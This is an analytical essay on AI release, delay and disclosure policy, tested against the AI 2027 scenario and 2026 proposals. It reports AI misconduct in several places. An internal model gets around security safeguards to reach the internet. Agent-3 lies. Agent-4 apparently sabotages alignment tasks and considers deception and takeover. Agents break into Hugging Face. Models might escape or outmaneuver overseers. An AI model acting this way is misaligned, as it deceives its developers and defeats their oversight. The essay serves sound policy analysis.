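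Anthropic and OpenAI have both delayed training. OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

A wait that starts when training ends would be hard to apply to OpenBrain, which never stops training Agent-2. The company could argue either that the 14 days never begin or that each day's change is too small to count. To avoid this, annawang suggests that the company file a fingerprint of each saved version of the model with an auditor and use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed. Training could continue in the meantime. Under a 14-day rule, OpenBrain's researchers would always be working with a two-week-old Agent-2, whether or not anyone outside the company could use it.

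## Which events in the story need secrecy, and whether earlier release would prevent them

Withholding its models limits who can object to what OpenBrain is doing, though it does not make the company much faster. AI Futures Notes attributes part of *AI 2027*'s outcome to this secrecy. Only the company and a few senior officials see the intelligence explosion, and the public's models are months behind, so nobody takes effective action. This explanation fits some of the story's main events much better than others.

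The table shows what would probably change if OpenBrain were more open from January 2027. "Disclosure alone" means OpenBrain publishes what its models can do and what its safety tests find, but lets no outsider use the models.

| Event | General release | Restricted release | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 (February) | Still happens | Still happens | Still happens |
| Rivals fail to get OpenBrain regulated (July) | Rivals have less to complain about | Depends on who gets access | Rivals start six months earlier |
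| Agent-4 develops goals of its own (September) | Still happens | Still happens | Still happens |
| A small group judges Agent-4's safety (September and October) | More scrutiny, but at great risk | More scrutiny, with independent tests | More scrutiny, without independent tests |
| Allies learn that they saw obsolete models (October) | Mostly avoided | Avoided for allies with access | Mostly avoided |
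| Public backlash (October) | Starts earlier and builds gradually | Little change | Starts earlier |

### The theft and the misaligned model

China would have reason to steal Agent-2's weights even if the public could use the model. In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese intelligence is already planning a theft in mid-2026, when anyone can pay to use Agent-1. It worries that it will get only one chance, so it has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 or wait for a better model. Someone with the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow and train the model further, whereas a paying customer can only send it requests.

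General release might make the theft of the model's weights easier, since more servers would hold copies. The thieves in the story use an insider's credentials to take about 4% of the model from each of roughly 25 servers, in under two hours. Better security might have stopped them, but the President adds security requirements too late, in February. Telling the White House a few weeks sooner could have helped, but telling the public would not have.

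Agent-4's bad goals don't depend on secrecy either. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training can't distinguish being honest from appearing honest. Customers using Agent-3 might have reported more of its lies, but OpenBrain's researchers already know that it lies, and they patch the problem and continue.

The theft also reduces what openness could achieve later. In October, the main argument against pausing Agent-4 is that DeepCent, China's leading AI company, is only two months behind. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland attributes China's closeness to the theft. He also says the team struggled to write a realistic good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a slowdown of two or three months. A well-informed public would have faced the same difficulty if alignment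 took longer than that.

### The events that depend on who knew

In July 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals realize that they can't keep up and ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the President's support. If OpenBrain had published Agent-2's test results in January, its rivals could have started lobbying before it briefed the White House in February. Their chances would have been better but still not good, since the President's advisers are tech industry leaders and the administration is afraid of losing to China. Releasing Agent-2 to the public would have helped the rivals' research but weakened their case for regulation.

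Openness could matter most when a small group has to judge Agent-4. The evidence against the model is suggestive but inconclusive. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add noise to it, as if it had been sabotaging those tasks, and probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Skeptics inside OpenBrain say the probes give false alarms. A few thousand outside researchers with access could have repeated these tests and tried others.

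But outsiders would have had very little time. The safety team finds the problem in September and the committee decides in October, while OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week. To have their methods ready, outsiders would have needed access starting with Agent-3 in the spring. OpenBrain could also have ignored them, as it ignores the evaluators' warnings about Agent-3-mini in July.

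The leaked memo suggests that disclosure alone can get a decision reconsidered. Lifland says in the interview that OpenBrain had at first decided to keep going, and that the leak added to the pressure at the decision point. But in the race ending, the committee still makes the wrong decision. Releasing Agent-4 to the public to get more scrutiny would have been reckless, given its "off-the-charts" bioweapons ability.

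America's allies are angry in October because they had not been told about Agent-4, although some of them got limited access to Agent-3 in August. Confidential briefings would have prevented the surprise without a public release, and might also have led to earlier European demands for a pause. Whether the briefings would have led to a treaty is less clear, because the White House rebuffs Chinese interest in arms control in August even though it already knows as much as anyone outside OpenBrain.

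Secrecy explains only part of the public backlash. A protest in Washington draws 10,000 people in late 2026, and 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July 2027. The October article adds a sense of betrayal, along with evidence that Agent-4 could automate most white-collar jobs. Earlier disclosure would probably have spread the anger over several months and given Congress time to hold hearings. Congress might still have done little, as it did in 2026 despite having months to read about Mythos Preview and Model 2.

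### The argument against delaying release alone

The AI Futures Notes post *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies and governments should not delay a model's release unless they also slow down its development and internal use. Its author, a member of the AI Futures Project who is giving personal views, is mainly concerned with two dangers: a misaligned AI taking over, and a small group using AI to take power. The argument goes like this:

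1. A company uses a new AI for research before the public has it.
2. That AI helps to build a more capable successor and shapes the successor's goals.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able to take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise the company uses it for research, and the cycle repeats.

The catastrophe happens after a release, but safety checks at that point may come too late to change the successor's goals, which come from the AI that did the research. In *AI 2027*, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December 2027, more than two years before its descendants kill almost everyone.

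A company could try never to release a dangerous successor, but the post gives several reasons to expect this to fail. A sufficiently capable AI could appear safe, or outmaneuver the people who want to hold it back. Competition would create strong pressure to use it. The AI might escape, or someone might steal the weights and release it.

Delaying release also does harm. Society has less time to understand what AI can do, power stays with the few who have the best models, and other people can't use those models for safety research or to reason and coordinate better. According to the post, releasing models only to partners, as in Project Glasswing, would probably not prevent most of these harms.

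The author therefore tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, does not think the model posed a significant risk of global catastrophe, and thinks the drawbacks of waiting outweighed the benefits. The author also says that companies should ideally release models that can almost or fully automate AI research before using them for that research.

Brinton and Patel turned that idea into specific proposals in late 2026. Brinton would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Patel would keep Amodei's proposed wait before internal use, but require the company to make the model publicly available for at least 90 days during that wait. Under Patel's rule, the public would have had Agent-3 for three months before OpenBrain could use it to build Agent-4.

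Patel mainly argues that building the next AI is far more dangerous than serving customers, so a model that isn't safe enough for the public can't be safe enough for research. He compares using such a model internally to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. He also argues that the problems a company must solve before a release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

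This last claim is too strong. A public model has to resist misuse because it is open to millions of strangers, some of whom want help with a bioweapon. A company can safely give trustworthy researchers a model that obeys harmful requests, provided the model has no harmful goals of its own. Patel is more convincing when the worry is about the model's own behavior. A company that says it can't control a model, as some of Mills's sources did, has no good reason to let that model do research.

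AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, was largely persuaded by Patel but doubts that 90 days without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe for research. The doubt is reasonable because customers mostly give a model short, low-stakes tasks, and a model like Agent-4 would have good reason to behave well until it was allowed to work on its successor.

Patel's rule would be a heavy burden for companies that depend on their own models. In a passage that AdamYedidia quotes, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. But a rule that covered only sales would miss this internal use. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute,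 Toh (2026) similarly calls for safeguards on risky uses hidden from the public as well as on public releases.

### The case for holding models back

People who favor restricted release worry that attackers would use a powerful model before defenders were ready. In a statement quoted in *Too dangerous to release*, Anthropic warned that Mythos-like abilities could affect economies, public safety and national security. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) supports this worry, reporting that Mythos could turn flaws it found in the Firefox browser into working attacks.

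Restricted release gives defenders a head start. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* and the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise's *The Deferral Trap* both describe this head start as the purpose of Project Glasswing.

A head start is most useful when defenders can fix the problem permanently. A software company can patch a flaw and send the fix to everyone, but nobody can make people immune to a new virus in a few weeks. AI Futures Notes agrees that biology probably favors attackers more than hacking does. It adds that refusing dangerous requests works better in biology because it hinders defenders less, whereas security researchers need much the same help as hackers. This supports releasing models with strict biology filters and giving defenders early access to hacking abilities.

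The two sides judged Mythos by different standards. AI Futures Notes asked whether it could cause a global catastrophe. A wave of attacks on hospitals and banks would be much less severe, but preventing one would still justify delaying release by a few months. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos widely on 24 February, the software industry had not fixed the thousands of flaws the model was about to find. Releasing it then would have given attackers the same chance to find them.

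The downside of waiting was also fairly small that spring, because Anthropic's models weren't yet close to replacing its researchers. The delay therefore seems justified, even if one accepts most of the argument in AI Futures Notes. That argument will be much stronger for a model that does most of the research itself.

A model could also be dangerous without being misused. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urges policymakers to ask what a capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect constraints. Restricting access to trusted partners doesn't address this risk, since the model could misbehave while working for one of them or for Anthropic itself.

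The other major objection to early release is that it speeds up rivals. AI Futures Notes calls this "plausibly the biggest downside". Faster rivals could bring dangerous AI sooner, and they would shrink the lead that a careful company might want to use for safety. The post's guess is that the benefits of release are still greater.

That guess is easier to accept for competition between American companies than for competition with China. The leading American companies are so close together that the one in front has little lead to lose. Their lead over Chinese models is larger and would matter more in a crisis like the one over Agent-4. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

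AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but says the effect over the next one to five years is unclear. It also considers keeping public models permanently behind the frontier to give defenders as large an advantage as possible. This might be the best policy against misuse, but it would be very expensive and need a lot of discipline. If a company later gave in and released a much better model, society could be less prepared than it would have been after a series of smaller steps.

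The post also concedes that delaying release could be a useful step toward delaying internal use. In November 2026, seven months after it held back Mythos Preview, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before research use, but it isn't clear that the first decision led to the second.

### Disclosure without general release

Kokotajlo proposed a compromise in April 2025, in the AI Futures Project post in which he predicted that companies would keep AGI secret. He wants the public to know what the best models can do and how their developers make the hard decisions, without giving terrorists the weights. He begins with a promise from chief executives not to train AGI in secret, and then suggests commitments or rules that would make the promise hard to break:

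- Once a company's models reach certain test scores, it publishes its best internal results on all the capabilities that matter.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers get closely monitored access to every model the company is still using internally, so that they can look for flaws and do alignment research.
- The company publishes a safety case, meaning its full argument for why it isn't endangering the public, and keeps it up to date. Employees can criticize it publicly without asking permission.

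Kokotajlo estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models and the arguments for their safety. The same few people would make the decisions, but they would hear a wider range of views. They would also find it harder to use AGI to seize power, because everyone else would know more about what was happening.

He used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race, which someone would win by neglecting safety or by using AI to grab power. The best hope seemed to be that responsible people would build AGI first. He now thinks that the race is happening anyway, and that even well-meaning winners would be tempted to abuse so much power. He also says his view of openness was too simple, since a company can reveal a great deal without publishing its weights.

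His claim that rivals will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless" has some support. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, one more announcement won't much change how hard rivals race.

But *AI 2027* contains a counterexample to Kokotajlo's claim. In mid-2026, China's leader, long suspicious of software companies, commits to a national AI project after hawks warn that the country can no longer ignore the race. He is reacting mostly to public information. By 2027 China has spies inside OpenBrain and is already trying very hard to catch up, so a public announcement would tell it little. The claim is therefore more convincing late in a race than early on.

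Real companies have also slowed down in response to bad news. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. Anthropic also delayed training for six weeks, although it says no incident prompted the delay. These pauses were short or partial, but companies racing as hard as they could would not have paused.

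The effect of disclosure probably depends on what a company discloses. High test scores could encourage rivals to spend more, while evidence that a model deceives its developers could make them more careful. This supports Kokotajlo's proposal for public safety cases more than his proposal for published scores. He also says that a safety case contains little that would help China race faster.

He doesn't expect openness alone to be enough. In 2025 he wrote that a serious slowdown would need international coordination. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's later plan, which he co-wrote, combines forced transparency with slower research and a wider spread of power, and aims to delay superintelligence until 2040.

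### Which gap each proposal would close

| Proposal | Release gap | Knowledge gap | Understanding gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release soon after training (AI Futures Notes) | Nearly closed | Nearly closed | Smaller, mostly for people who use the model for hard tasks |
| Release before research use (Patel, Brinton) | Closed for research | Closed before research begins | Smaller, with 90 days to adjust under Patel's rule |
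| Early access for defenders (Project Glasswing) | Open | Closed for partners, and for others if the company announces it | Smaller for partners |
| Published internal test scores (Kokotajlo) | Open | Closed for the abilities tested | Little change |
| Access for 10,000 researchers (Kokotajlo) | Open | Closed for experts, and soon for most others | Smaller for experts |
| Public safety cases (Kokotajlo) | Open | Closed for known risks | Smaller for people who read them |
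| Evaluators with the access of employees (Amodei) | Open | Closed for evaluators, and for others if they can publish | Smaller for evaluators |

Amodei says that Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Lifland supports requiring companies to use them, and agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block a company's internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release. That power would address the danger described in AI Futures Notes more directly than any rule about customers would. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving the government this power but prefers it to trusting the companies.

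Kokotajlo's plan for 10,000 researchers fits the events of *AI 2027* better than general release does. It would let independent experts test Agent-4 without giving the model to terrorists. AI Futures Notes would object that a select group can't replace millions of users, which is probably true for broad public awareness. But the committee in October 2027 needs to know whether Agent-4 is deceiving its developers, and ordinary customers are unlikely to find that out.

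None of these proposals would do much to reduce disbelief among people who never use the models for anything difficult. In the scenario, even the White House's briefings don't overcome that disbelief. More briefings from OpenBrain might not have helped, because the company had an obvious interest in what officials believed. Independent researchers who had tested the models could have told officials which of the company's claims to trust.
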